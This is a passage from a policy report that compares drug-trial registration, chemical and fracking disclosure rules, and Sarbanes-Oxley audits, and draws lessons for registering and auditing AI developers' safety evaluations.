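On-site inspection should be the normal arrangement, partly because it spares the state the expense of buying or renting enough chips to run each model. A government copy is worth the risk mainly when officials cannot run a classified test safely on a company's premises, or have good reason to think the company would interfere. Escrow is easier to justify, since an encrypted copy kept offline is harder to steal and preserves evidence that a developer might otherwise delete. But a regulator could first require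 developers to keep every released version for several years and record its fingerprint, and use escrow only for developers it does not trust to do so.

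## Drug trials: registering studies and reporting results

A regulator that can examine a developer's model may still not know about tests the developer left out of its reports. Medicine had this problem earlier, when a company could test a drug several times and publish only the trials that went well, so doctors prescribed it on incomplete evidence. Since 2007, American law has required sponsors, the companies and universities responsible for trials, to register many trials in a public database and later post the results. Many sponsors have not posted their results, and by May 2026 the government had not fined any of them.

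### How journals made antidepressants look better

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a drug before a company can sell it. The company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in its application and state in advance how it will measure and analyse the results. It then hands over the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians analyse themselves. The agency's files are therefore a fuller record of these trials than the journals are.

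Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with the published journal articles. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. For each trial, the researchers looked for an article that matched on details such as the drug, doses, number of patients and lead investigator. If they found none, they asked the company, eventually by certified letter, before counting the trial as unpublished.

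| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as positive anyway | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The articles covered 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared successful. The FDA considered only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive.

In the 11 trials that journals presented as positive against the FDA's judgement, the drug had not clearly beaten a placebo on the primary outcome, the measure researchers choose in advance to judge whether a treatment works. The articles highlighted some other result instead, and nine left out the primary result. Researchers who measure enough things can usually find something to highlight. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one measure, it has about a 40% chance of appearing to work on at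 least one of ten unrelated measures.

The drugs worked on average, but the journals overstated their benefit by about a third. The average gap between drug and placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

### What American sponsors must file

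Congress had already created a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, under a 1997 law. The 2007 law made registration and results reporting compulsory for many more trials, and a detailed rule took effect in January 2017. The requirements cover trials of FDA-regulated drugs, biological products and medical devices, but not phase 1 trials, which are usually the first in people, or feasibility studies of devices. The registry held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but the law does not apply to most of them, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

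A sponsor must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, according to Relias Media's *Highlights from Final Rule on Clinical Trial Results Submissions*. The registration covers the trial's purpose and design, who can take part, and the primary and secondary outcomes. The deadline falls after enrolment begins, but usually long before anyone knows the results. The sponsor must post summary results and any harm to participants within a year of the trial's primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the primary outcome.

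If a sponsor misses the deadline, the FDA can send a warning called a pre-notice, then a formal notice giving it 30 days to comply. After that, the agency can fine it up to $10,000 for all violations in one proceeding, and the government can withhold federal grants, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026) reports that fines can reach $10,000 a day. That comes to about $3.7 million a year, which would worry a university much more than a company with a successful drug.

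The paperwork is substantial but spread across many sponsors. PolicyRisk's *Government Asks Permission to Keep Doing Its Job*, which summarizes a National Institutes of Health (NIH) notice, reports the agency's estimate of 1,411,181 hours a year for all sponsors combined. That is the work of about 700 full-time employees at 2,000 hours a year each. The estimate does not show how long it takes to report a single trial, which probably varies a lot with the trial's size and complexity.

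### Europe publishes the companies' own reports

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) goes further for drugs that companies apply to sell across the EU. It publishes much of the clinical evidence in the application, including trial protocols, statistical methods and full study reports, but not data on individual patients. Its publication policy, relaunched after a suspension, now requires it to do so within 120 days of its expert committee's opinion on the drug, according to Mondaq's *Relaunch of the EMA's Policy on the Proactive Publication of Clinical Data*.

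Companies first remove anything that could identify a patient. They can also propose redacting commercially confidential information, but must justify each redaction to EMA. EMA's *Clinical data publication* states that clinical data is generally not commercially confidential, though a study report may contain some information that is. Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy* reports that the agency had rejected most proposed redactions.

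The European procedure makes excessive redaction much harder than does California's SB 53, which lets developers decide what to redact. But it gives companies a reason to put less in their reports. Citeline describes an official at the drug company Janssen advising others that the safest way to protect a secret was to leave it out of the report. An AI regulator that copied the European rule would therefore also need to specify what a report must contain.

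### How many sponsors comply?

In March 2026, the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about trials that seemed to be missing results. FDA analysts had found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers. An independent tracker puts the share at 21.5%, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial results to be public, blames the way Congress wrote the law. Officials have to study each trial's file to find out whether the law requires results, which makes violations slow and expensive to prove.

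Researchers sometimes leave results unreported without meaning to hide them. TranspariMED thinks deliberate concealment is less common at universities, where writing up a failed treatment does little for a researcher's career. Some researchers also publish in journals but don't report their results in the registry. For 1,091 trials linked to seven California universities, *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found journal articles for 69% but registry results for only 46%, though the law did not necessarily cover all of these trials.

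When a trial has both a registry entry and a published paper, the two often differ. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared large late-stage trials published in leading journals with their registry entries and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of them. Some discrepancies may have been trivial, but nobody could have checked for them without the registry.

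Soon after the March messages, FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* reported that the FDA had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports two more formal notices in October. The agency has also refused a petition to start imposing fines, citing its discretion, but it agreed to publish its pre-notices (Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*).

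Europe's experience suggests that cheaper methods, such as publishing compliance figures and sending reminders, can help. A European law in force since 2022 gives sponsors 12 months to post results. In an early study of 234 trials whose results were due, 116 had reported on time, 20 had reported late and 98 had not reported properly (Bruckner, *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*). Twenty health groups complained to the European Medicines Agency in June 2026. The agency then began publishing quarterly figures on the share of trials with missing results and offered sponsors email reminders in addition to the registry's automatic ones.

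Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, reports that by the autumn, fewer than 10% of trials whose results were due had none. Some of the improvement may come from a difference in counting, because regulators know which sponsors have had extensions and do not seem to check whether an uploaded document contains the results the law requires.

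### Did registration change the findings?

If researchers used to pick their best outcome after seeing the data, compulsory registration should have made positive results less common. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found such a fall among 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the same American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

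All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had been. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a measure of heart health other than their main one. Without registration, their researchers might have presented that measure as the main result, and the share of positive trials might have changed very little.

However, 55 trials is a small sample, and because registration arrived for all of them at the same time, the study cannot separate its effect from anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations:

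| Possible explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Later trials compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos | Unlikely: 60% of earlier trials and 64% of later ones used placebos |
| Companies had less influence on later trials | Unlikely: 23 of the 25 later trials had company money or medicines |
| Ordinary heart care improved, so a new treatment had less to add | Plausible, and the study could not rule it out |
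| The institute took a more direct part in designing and running trials | Plausible: it did so in nearly 80% of later trials, while researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones |

The fall does not seem to be due to later trials measuring outcomes that are harder to improve. About half of the earlier trials measured something like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug can improve without preventing a heart attack. But among the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's list that measured illness or death, 7 of 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

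Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) provide a second comparison in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, which repeats the earlier analysis for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 trials without positive results, or 47%, compared with a slightly revised 11% for the older drugs. The amount by which journals exaggerated the drugs' benefit fell by half. The sample is again small, and lawsuits and bad publicity may have changed companies' behaviour as much as the rules did. Fines cannot explain the change, because the FDA had not imposed any.

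Together, the two studies make it likely that registration reduced selective reporting, but neither can show by how much.

### Registering AI evaluations

Suppose Larch, an AI developer, wants to show that its next model cannot help an amateur grow a virus. Under a registration rule, Larch would file a plan before testing. The plan would describe the test, including its settings and the number of runs, and give the score at which Larch would add safeguards. Afterwards, Larch would report every registered test, including any it abandoned. If it registered a test under ten settings and published only the most reassuring score, anyone with the plan could see that nine scores were missing.

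Some plans would contain dangerous details. Larch could publish a fingerprint of such a plan, as it might for its weights, and show the plan itself to a regulator. The register would need to count the fingerprints, because otherwise Larch could file ten plans and later reveal only the one that turned out well.

Turner and colleagues could measure selective publication only because the FDA had a fuller record of drug trials than the journals did. Nobody outside the developers has such a record of AI safety tests, so nobody knows what share goes unreported. Even a confidential register would let researchers measure that share later.

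Rules for AI tests would have to differ from those for drug trials, partly because AI models are replaced so quickly. OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 in about seven months, so with a one-year deadline, results would often come out when few people still used the model. Developers would have to report results by the day of release. To keep the work manageable, they could register one standing plan for all their models and file only the changes.

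AI tests are also easier to repeat than drug trials. A drug company can hardly rehearse a large trial in secret, because it needs hundreds of patients and the doctors to treat them. Larch could run a test overnight, look at the score and register the test the next morning as though it were new. Registration would therefore work best for tests that outsiders run with questions Larch has not seen, or for tests run on computers that automatically log every attempt. Easy repetition also has an advantage, since a regulator with access to the model could rerun Larch's test for far less than a second drug trial would cost.

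A drug company has a reason to run its trial carefully, because it wants to find an effect and a careless trial will often miss one. Larch has the opposite incentive in its safety test. It wants to find nothing, which is more likely if it puts less effort into drawing out the model's abilities. A plan for a safety test should therefore commit the developer to a minimum effort, such as a set number of attempts or hours of expert work. Testers should still be free to pursue something unexpected, as long as they say it was not in the plan.

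The most important difference between AI and drugs is that AI developers generally need no approval to release a model. Drug companies give the FDA their unfavourable trials because they cannot sell the drug otherwise. Where the only threat is a fine that is never imposed, more than a fifth of the required results are missing. An AI register backed only by occasional fines would probably have similar gaps, although Europe's experience suggests that reminders and published compliance rates could narrow them.

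Medical journals also pushed for registration. In 2004, a group of leading editors announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and the next year registrations rose by 73% in five months, according to Turner and colleagues. Many journals have since applied the rule inconsistently. Large customers could put similar pressure on AI developers. For example, a government could buy only models whose developers had registered their safety tests.

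## Chemicals: pollution reports and fracking fluids

Drug registries mainly help to correct the medical record, while American disclosure rules for chemicals also aim to make companies pollute less by showing outsiders what they release or use. Researchers have closely studied two sets of these rules, one for toxic releases from industrial plants and one for the fluids that oil and gas companies use in fracking. The fracking rules probably made rivers and streams cleaner, but they may also have helped companies copy their rivals and discouraged some from trying new recipes.

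### The Toxics Release Inventory

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, in a law on communities' right to know about chemical hazards. Each year, plants report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) how much of each listed chemical they released, and the agency publishes the figures for each plant. Companies with at least ten employees must report if they make or process more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or use 10,000 pounds in some other way, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Toxics Release Inventory*, which is critical of the programme. EPA (2025) published preliminary figures for 2024 from more than 21,000 facilities.

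The inventory does not limit what a plant may release, so it can reduce pollution only if somebody reacts to the figures. Journalists and investors both reacted to the first figures, published in 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with larger releases, and that companies that reported releases lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures were published. Investors had evidently learned something they did not expect, but the fall in share prices does not show that any plant later polluted less.

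Earlier research found that the inventory did not influence what households did, but Sanders found that people revised their beliefs about local pollution when the government added more data.

### Did releases really fall?

According to EPA, reported releases fell by 54% over 25 years, while the American economy grew by 75%. However, *EPA: Chemical pollution climbed in first years of Biden's term* (Borst, 2025) reports that releases rose from 3.05 billion pounds in 2021 to 3.35 billion in 2023.

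It is hard to tell how much of the long-term fall the inventory caused. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon point out in *Internalizing Externalities* (2025) that researchers have no emissions data from before the inventory began, so they cannot compare plants' conduct with and without it. Pollution laws, new technology and factory closures could have reduced releases anyway.

Some reported reductions may also not be real, because plants report their own figures. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reported air emissions with readings from EPA's pollution monitors. When companies reported a large fall, the monitors did not always show a similar one. Monitors also pick up chemicals from other sources, so the mismatch doesn't prove false reporting, but it is a good reason not to accept the totals without checking them.

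De Marchi and Hamilton also used a check based on Benford's Law. In many sets of natural measurements, about 30% of the figures begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9. If the monitors' readings follow a pattern like this but the companies' reported figures do not, someone may have guessed or invented the reported figures.

Errors can also make a plant look worse than it is. A ProPublica reporter investigated an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland and found that it did not exist. EPA tries to catch such mistakes by calling plants about suspicious entries, such as the largest changes from the year before, according to its *TRI Data Quality*. An AI regulator would have no equivalent of the air monitors if it received only developers' accounts of their own tests and could not examine the models.

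### What fracking companies must disclose

In fracking (hydraulic fracturing), a company drills into shale and pumps in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure to crack the rock and release oil or gas. Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2018), in *Learning by Viewing?*, note that chemicals typically make up only 2% to 3% of one common type of fluid. But a well may take five million gallons of fluid, so even 1% is 50,000 gallons. Some of the fluid comes back up, along with very salty water from deep underground, and the company has to handle this waste without spilling it.

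In 2005, Congress exempted most fracking from a federal rule on underground injection, so that rule did not require companies to name their chemicals. States began to require disclosure in 2010. *Hydraulic fracturing chemicals reporting* (Konschnik and Dayalu, 2016) reports that 28 states required it, and that 23 of them directed companies to an online registry called FracFocus.

For each well, the company typically reports its name, the well's location, the date of the work and the amount of water used. It also lists each chemical with its identification number, supplier and maximum concentration. The deadline is usually 30 to 120 days after drilling starts or the well is complete. At first, people could download only one form at a time from the FracFocus registry, which made it hard to compare wells. The registry began publishing the data in bulk in May 2015.

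Some companies had posted forms voluntarily. But Wang, of the research institute Resources for the Future, found that companies with little public profile were much less likely to join voluntary environmental programmes. Most of the 238 companies in the study had not appeared in the news in the two years before FracFocus opened, so a voluntary scheme would probably have missed many of them.

### Overuse of the trade secret exemption

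Every state lets companies withhold a chemical's identity as a trade secret, but they must still report how much of it they used. The EPA found a withholding rate of 11% for 2011 to 2013. Konschnik and Dayalu found a rate of 16.5% on forms from 2013 to April 2015, according to Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?* Differences between the two analyses may explain part of the rise, but Konschnik had expected companies to grow more comfortable with disclosure.

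Some of these claims protect real secrets, but others seem opportunistic. *Comply or Explain* (Jiang, 2024) found that companies with little innovation to protect withheld more chemicals when no one was monitoring nearby. A company worried only about rivals would have no obvious reason to respond to monitoring.

Secrecy can do harm in an emergency. *An Environmental FOIA*, an article in the *California Law Review*, describes a massive fire at an Ohio oil well where Halliburton had kept the identities of chemicals secret. The article argues that the state could have properly assessed the danger to people nearby if it had known what the chemicals were.

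Changing the form's layout may reduce the conflict between safety and secrecy. Companies can list the ingredients of each commercial product they used, or put all the well's chemicals in a single list. With a single list, a resident can still see that a well contains methanol, but a rival finds it harder to work out what each product contains. Konschnik and Dayalu found that withholding was more than 75% lower on single-list forms, though the companies that chose this layout may have been more open to begin with.

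Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi report in *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18* that supporters widely encouraged this format from 2016. The format did not solve the problem, and Underhill et al. (2024), who examined claims from 2014 to 2022, still call withheld identities "a major absence" in the data.

California's SB 53 lets AI developers decide what to redact as a trade secret, so it could lead to the same kind of overuse. States differ in how much a fracking company must do to justify a trade-secret claim. An AI law could require developers to defend a sample of their redactions to an official.

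### Did the water get cleaner?

Bonetti and colleagues provide the best evidence that these rules changed what companies did. They collected 325,351 measurements of surface water taken in 16 states between 2006 and 2019, along with the locations of 154,324 fracked wells. They looked at bromide, chloride, barium and strontium, four substances common in fracking wastewater, which they call salts. Companies do not report these measurements, so they could not make the water look cleaner by filing false forms.

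The researchers compared watersheds (areas that drain to the same point) with and without fracking, before and after each state's rule took effect. If chloride fell by 12% in a watershed with fracking and by 2% in a similar one nearby without it, they would attribute the difference, about 10 percentage points, to the rule. Because states adopted their rules at different times, a national change in technology is unlikely to explain the results.

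Salt concentrations fell by 14% relative to other watersheds in the same state, and by 9% relative to those in the same river sub-basin. The change in bromide alone was not statistically significant. Concentrations did not fall significantly where companies drilled only conventional wells, which the rules did not cover.

Companies drilled slightly fewer wells, but more than 90% of the improvement came from less pollution per well. Salt levels near a new well normally rise between 91 and 180 days after drilling starts, when large amounts of wastewater reach the surface. After the rules took effect, this rise was 22% smaller. Spills and leaks also became less common in the four states with suitable records.

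Public attention explains the fall in salt better than changes in the fracking fluids do. Companies reported using a smaller share of hazardous chemicals, but this cannot account for the fall because most of the salt comes from the rock, not from the chemicals on the forms. Once the rules took effect, local newspapers wrote more about fracking and the environment, groups opposed to fracking gained volunteers, and protests became more common. Water quality improved more in places that already had a local newspaper or an environmental group, and it improved further after FracFocus made its forms easier to find and use.

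These findings are limited because states did not adopt the disclosure rules at random, and some were also changing their rules on drilling and wastewater, although the results held when the researchers allowed for this. The evidence on public pressure is weaker than the evidence on water, because places with active newspapers and campaigners may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

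The pollution at stake was also modest. The same three researchers had shown in *Large-sample evidence on the impact of unconventional oil and gas development* (*Science*, 2021) that new wells were associated with very small increases in three of the salts, with levels well below toxic limits. The salts are mainly a sign that wastewater has escaped, so a fall in salt does not measure how much safer the water became.

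### Did companies copy one another's recipes?

Gas companies had warned that the forms would reveal their secrets. Fetter and colleagues tested this in Pennsylvania, where companies had to give their recipes to the state from February 2011 but did not have to publish them on FracFocus until April 2012. Between those dates, rivals had little access to the state's files. The researchers obtained some of these early recipes, partly through public records requests, so they could see what companies were doing before rivals could easily find out. In total, they had recipes for 4,862 wells.

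Two recipes can be alike because one company copied the other or because both hired the same kind of engineer. To separate these explanations, the researchers scored every pair of wells for similarity, from 0 (no chemicals in common) to 1 (indistinguishable). They then checked whether the earlier recipe was already on FracFocus when the other company fracked the later well. Companies uploaded their forms at very different speeds, so at any time some recent recipes were visible and others were not. If the whole industry had just been moving towards better recipes, visibility should have made no difference.

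Wells produced more gas when their fracking fluid recipes resembled the visible recipes of productive companies, but resemblance to hidden recipes had no clear effect. For an otherwise average well in northeastern Pennsylvania drilled by a company called Hunt, the researchers' model predicts 403,000 cubic feet of gas per foot of well in the first six months if the resemblance to visible recipes is fairly low (the 25th percentile). If it is fairly high (the 75th percentile), the prediction is 520,000, or 29% more. The estimated effect is about two-fifths smaller when the researchers account for how much gas lay underground.

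The direct evidence of copying is weaker. Making recipes visible raised the similarity between different companies' recipes by at most 0.013. Recipes from the same company were about 0.19 more alike than recipes from different companies, so publication closed at most about 7% of that gap. In a separate comparison of wells whose fracking contractors were known, visible recipes were slightly less similar than hidden ones. Sharing a contractor raised similarity by about 0.10, so contractors probably spread more knowledge between companies than FracFocus did.

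A given mixture should work equally well whether or not the engineers know that a rival has used it. A 2021 draft of the same paper acknowledges this puzzle and suggests that companies learned something from the forms besides the recipe. For example, a form gives the well's location, from which an engineer can learn what kind of rock the recipe suited. This is plausible, but it means that the extra gas may not have come from copying the chemicals alone.

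### Did companies experiment less?

If rivals can copy a successful experiment, a company has less reason to pay for one. Fetter and colleagues counted a well as experimental if its recipe did not fit any cluster of similar recipes among the previous 1,000 wells. They fixed the number at 1,000 so that later recipes would not seem less original just because there were more earlier wells to compare them with. The share of wells that were experimental fell from 6.6% before public disclosure to 3.8% afterwards.

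The table divides companies into quarters by productivity. A rival's well "followed" an experiment if its recipe closely resembled the experimental one.

| Companies | Experimental wells, before | Experimental wells, after | Rivals' wells that followed, before | Rivals' wells that followed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least productive quarter | 7.4% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Second quarter | 4.9% | 1.5% | 0.03% | 0.21% |
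| Third quarter | 2.0% | 3.0% | 0.18% | 0.56% |
| Most productive quarter | 10.3% | 3.5% | 0.06% | 0.64% |

The most productive companies cut back sharply on experiments just as rivals began to follow theirs more often, as one would expect if publication had made experiments less profitable. But the least productive companies cut back even more in proportion, and fear of imitation cannot explain that, because nobody followed their experiments. They may have stopped looking for their own recipes because they could now use better ones, which would save them money with little loss to anyone else.

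The figures from before disclosure also cover only seven months and 38 experimental wells. The industry was young and might have settled on standard recipes anyway. Fetter and colleagues do not assess whether the benefit of spreading good recipes outweighed the loss of new ones.

### What this implies for training methods

Pennsylvania's rule was unusually useful to imitators because companies already had to report how much gas each well produced, so rivals could compare the fracking fluid used in a well with its output. AI developers would be in a similar position if a law made them publish the exact mix of their training data or the answers they rewarded in post-training, since anyone can already see how well a released model does on public tests.

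The European and Californian rules on training data require much less than a full recipe. The EU template lets developers keep their mix of sources private, much as a single list of chemicals hides what each product contains. The fracking evidence is therefore a weak argument against these summaries of training data, but a reasonable one against publishing full training recipes. Legislators who want full recipes published could allow a delay, because Fetter and colleagues found that recent fracking recipes were the most useful to imitators.

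Disclosure rules could also have developers give their training recipes only to a regulator. According to the 2021 draft, many benefits of the fracking forms, such as tracing contamination and helping emergency crews, would not require publication if the regulator were competent. But confidential forms would not have brought protesters to a well or given a local newspaper anything to report. Information about risks and safeguards is more likely than a training recipe to create that kind of public pressure, and it usually gives rivals less to copy.

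Even then, public pressure might work less well on AI developers than it did on gas companies. People who live near a well share a river and often a newspaper, and know which company to complain about. People harmed by a faulty model may live anywhere and never hear of one another, so large customers and national campaign groups would probably have to apply much of the pressure that neighbours applied in the gas fields.

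## Company accounts: audited disclosure and small firms

American plants calculate their own toxic releases, and the EPA looks into suspicious figures afterwards. Companies listed on American stock exchanges face a stricter rule, because an independent auditor must examine their accounts and, at larger companies, the procedures that produce them. These audits probably make accounts more reliable, but they cost small companies more in proportion to their size, and some companies stayed small to avoid them. In Europe, the duty to publish accounts seems to have discouraged some small firms from innovating.

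### What listed companies publish and who checks it

A listed American company files annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets. It must also announce important events, such as the discovery that its earlier accounts were wrong. An outside accounting firm audits the annual accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatements.

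Congress added to these duties in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 404 covers internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent and catch errors and fraud in its accounts. For example, a company might have one employee approve new suppliers and another pay them, so that neither could invent a supplier and keep the money.

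*Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a study by the US Government Accountability Office, describes the two parts of section 404. Under section 404(a), managers of every listed company must assess its controls each year and publish their conclusion. They cannot call the controls effective if they find a material weakness, a flaw that could let a serious misstatement through. Under section 404(b), a larger company's auditor must also test the controls and publish its own opinion. The act also created a board to set auditing standards, inspect accounting firms and punish those that break the rules.

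An auditor of AI tests could work in a similar way. It could check that the computers at Larch, the invented AI developer, log every test run and that nobody can delete a bad result, though it could not rerun every test Larch reports.

### Does the second opinion help?

Many managers admit to problems with their own controls, even though they have a reason to prefer a favourable conclusion. According to Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures*, 37.3% of the smallest class of filers had adverse reports on their controls in fiscal 2025, compared with 3.8% of the largest. Very few of the smaller companies pay for an auditor's opinion on their controls, so most of their adverse reports must have come from managers. Managers are probably more likely to admit to failures because the rules define what counts as one, whereas SB 53 lets an AI developer choose its own danger thresholds.

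An auditor's favourable opinion does not guarantee accurate accounts. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct their accounts, which found that auditors had warned about the controls at 34% of them, either while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The other 66% had received a favourable opinion, which the auditors revised only after the problem became public. Cunningham (2025) told a House subcommittee that accounts can be wrong despite strong controls, or accurate despite weak ones.

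It is also hard to show that section 404(b) prevents errors, because the companies it exempts are smaller and often younger than the rest. Between 2014 and 2016, an average of 4% of recently listed "emerging growth companies", which are exempt, made material corrections to their accounts each year. But the rate was 2.5% for other exempt companies and 2.7% for mid-sized companies that did need the auditor's opinion. *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of the research, concluded that the quality of accounts seemed to have risen since the act, but found only weak evidence that the act was the cause.

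### What it costs large and small companies

Auditors don't bill separately for section 404(b), so GAO examined how total audit fees changed when companies lost their exemption. In a sample of 98 companies, the median rise was $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies paid auditors to help them prepare. They rose by only $47,000 the year after. After adjusting for revenue, GAO found that audit fees were 19% higher for companies subject to the rule. It cautions that the sample does not represent all listed companies.

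Companies also spend money on their own staff and software. In a 2023 survey that GAO cites, companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million a year on internal compliance, and those with more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. Spending $1 million would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $1 billion, while spending $1.8 million would be 0.009% for one with revenue of $20 billion.

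The burden can be much heavier for a company with few sales. One biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fees to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens* reports that the chief executive of Arcutis, which develops treatments for skin diseases, told Congress the company had spent $11 million on section 404(b) so far. Both companies have an interest in looser rules, but GAO's other evidence also shows that small companies pay more in proportion to their size.

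In *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, Iliev (2010) measured the effect on small companies more directly. American companies could delay complying with section 404 if their public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors, was below $75 million. Iliev used this threshold to separate the effect of section 404 from other changes affecting small companies at the time. The companies that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, as Congress might have hoped, but overall, compliance reduced the market value of small companies.

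These years were unusually expensive because the first companies to comply had little official guidance and had to compete for a limited supply of qualified auditors. Another study that GAO cites found that audit fees rose by more than 50% for companies that became subject to section 404(b) between 2004 and 2007, compared with GAO's recent median increase of 13%. Regulators simplified the auditing standard in 2007, and auditors gained experience. An AI law could avoid some of the early expense if officials published auditing standards well before the first audits were due.

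### Companies that stayed small

The delay for companies below $75 million gave those just under the threshold a reason to stay there. In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found that some of them stayed below it.

A company can manage its public float quite precisely. If outsiders hold 10 million shares worth $7.60 each, the float is $76 million. If the company then spends about $3 million buying back 400,000 of them and the price does not change, the float falls to about $73 million. A temporary fall in the share price could also lower the measured float, because the SEC measured it on only one day a year, the last business day of the company's second fiscal quarter.

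In a 2008 draft of the paper, Gao and colleagues compared companies below the threshold with slightly larger ones that already had to comply. The larger companies had little reason to shrink to just under $75 million, because they could stop complying only if both their revenue and their float fell below $25 million for two years. The researchers then checked how the same kinds of company had behaved between 1999 and 2001, before the act. After the act, the chance that a smaller company would still be under the threshold a year later was 8.5 percentage points higher than the comparison predicted.

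These companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings in the quarter when the SEC measured their float. The effects were weaker at companies further below the threshold, which supports the explanation that they were trying to stay below it.

Gao and colleagues could not tell whether managers were protecting shareholders from a wasteful expense or keeping auditors away from their own conduct. *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* found that avoidance was more likely at companies with powerful chief executives, which hints at the second motive.

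Later evidence is mixed. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal to loosen the rules, cites a study that found companies clustering just below $75 million from 2003 to 2009 but hardly at all from 2010 to 2015. Falling audit costs may have given companies less reason to stay below that threshold. Another study found clustering below three thresholds between 1992 and 2018, mainly because companies borrowed instead of issuing shares.

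### What published accounts did to innovation in Europe

Section 404(b) makes companies pay for an audit, which can leave them less money for innovation. Allen (2025) told the House subcommittee that the requirement may have reduced both innovation spending and results at young companies. A duty to publish can also reduce innovation by informing rivals. *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) studied European rules that mainly changed what companies published, since exempt companies still had to prepare full accounts for their shareholders.

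EU law requires limited-liability companies to publish their accounts even if they are not listed on a stock exchange. Full accounts include profits, costs and a managers' report on strategy and research. Countries can let smaller private companies publish much less, often just a shortened balance sheet, and the size limits vary by country. For most of the period, EU law capped these limits at about €4 million in assets, €8 million in sales and 50 employees.

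A limit based on assets applies to more companies in an industry that needs expensive machinery than in one that needs only desks and computers. The researchers therefore calculated the share of firms in each industry that each country's limits would cover. They used the same Europe-wide spread of company sizes for every country so that a local boom could not distort the comparison. They then compared these shares with confidential innovation surveys covering up to 26 countries from 2000 to 2018.

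When the rules covered an extra 10% of an industry's firms, the share of firms that innovated was about 5% lower. For instance, if 40% of firms would otherwise have introduced a new product or process, the share would fall to 38%. The average firm also spent less on innovation, but the industry's total spending did not fall, because a few firms, mostly large ones, spent more and offset the cuts by many small ones.

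The firms that had to publish were worse off on average, while their competitors, suppliers and customers gained from reading the accounts. A small manufacturer's accounts might show high profits on a specialised valve, which could prompt a larger company to start making one. In another survey that Breuer and colleagues cite, 48% of European private firms said they had downloaded a competitor's accounts. Firms subject to the rules had lower profit margins and fewer sales from products new to the market. They also found it easier to raise money, but this did not make up for the loss.

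A second test comes from Germany, which barely enforced the EU rules until it introduced escalating fines in 2007. The share of companies that complied then rose from 5–10% to more than 90%. Breuer and colleagues compared local markets where many firms had limited liability with those where fewer did. The number of innovating firms fell where the reform affected more firms, and here total spending on innovation fell too. The decline came largely from niche markets with only one or two firms, where firms had profits to hide and few other firms to learn from.

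The study doesn't show whether society was worse off, because the researchers could not measure the value of the innovations or follow their effects into other industries and countries. Europe's largest firms must publish their accounts regardless of the size limits, so the rules the researchers compared mainly affected smaller firms. That may partly explain why large firms gained.

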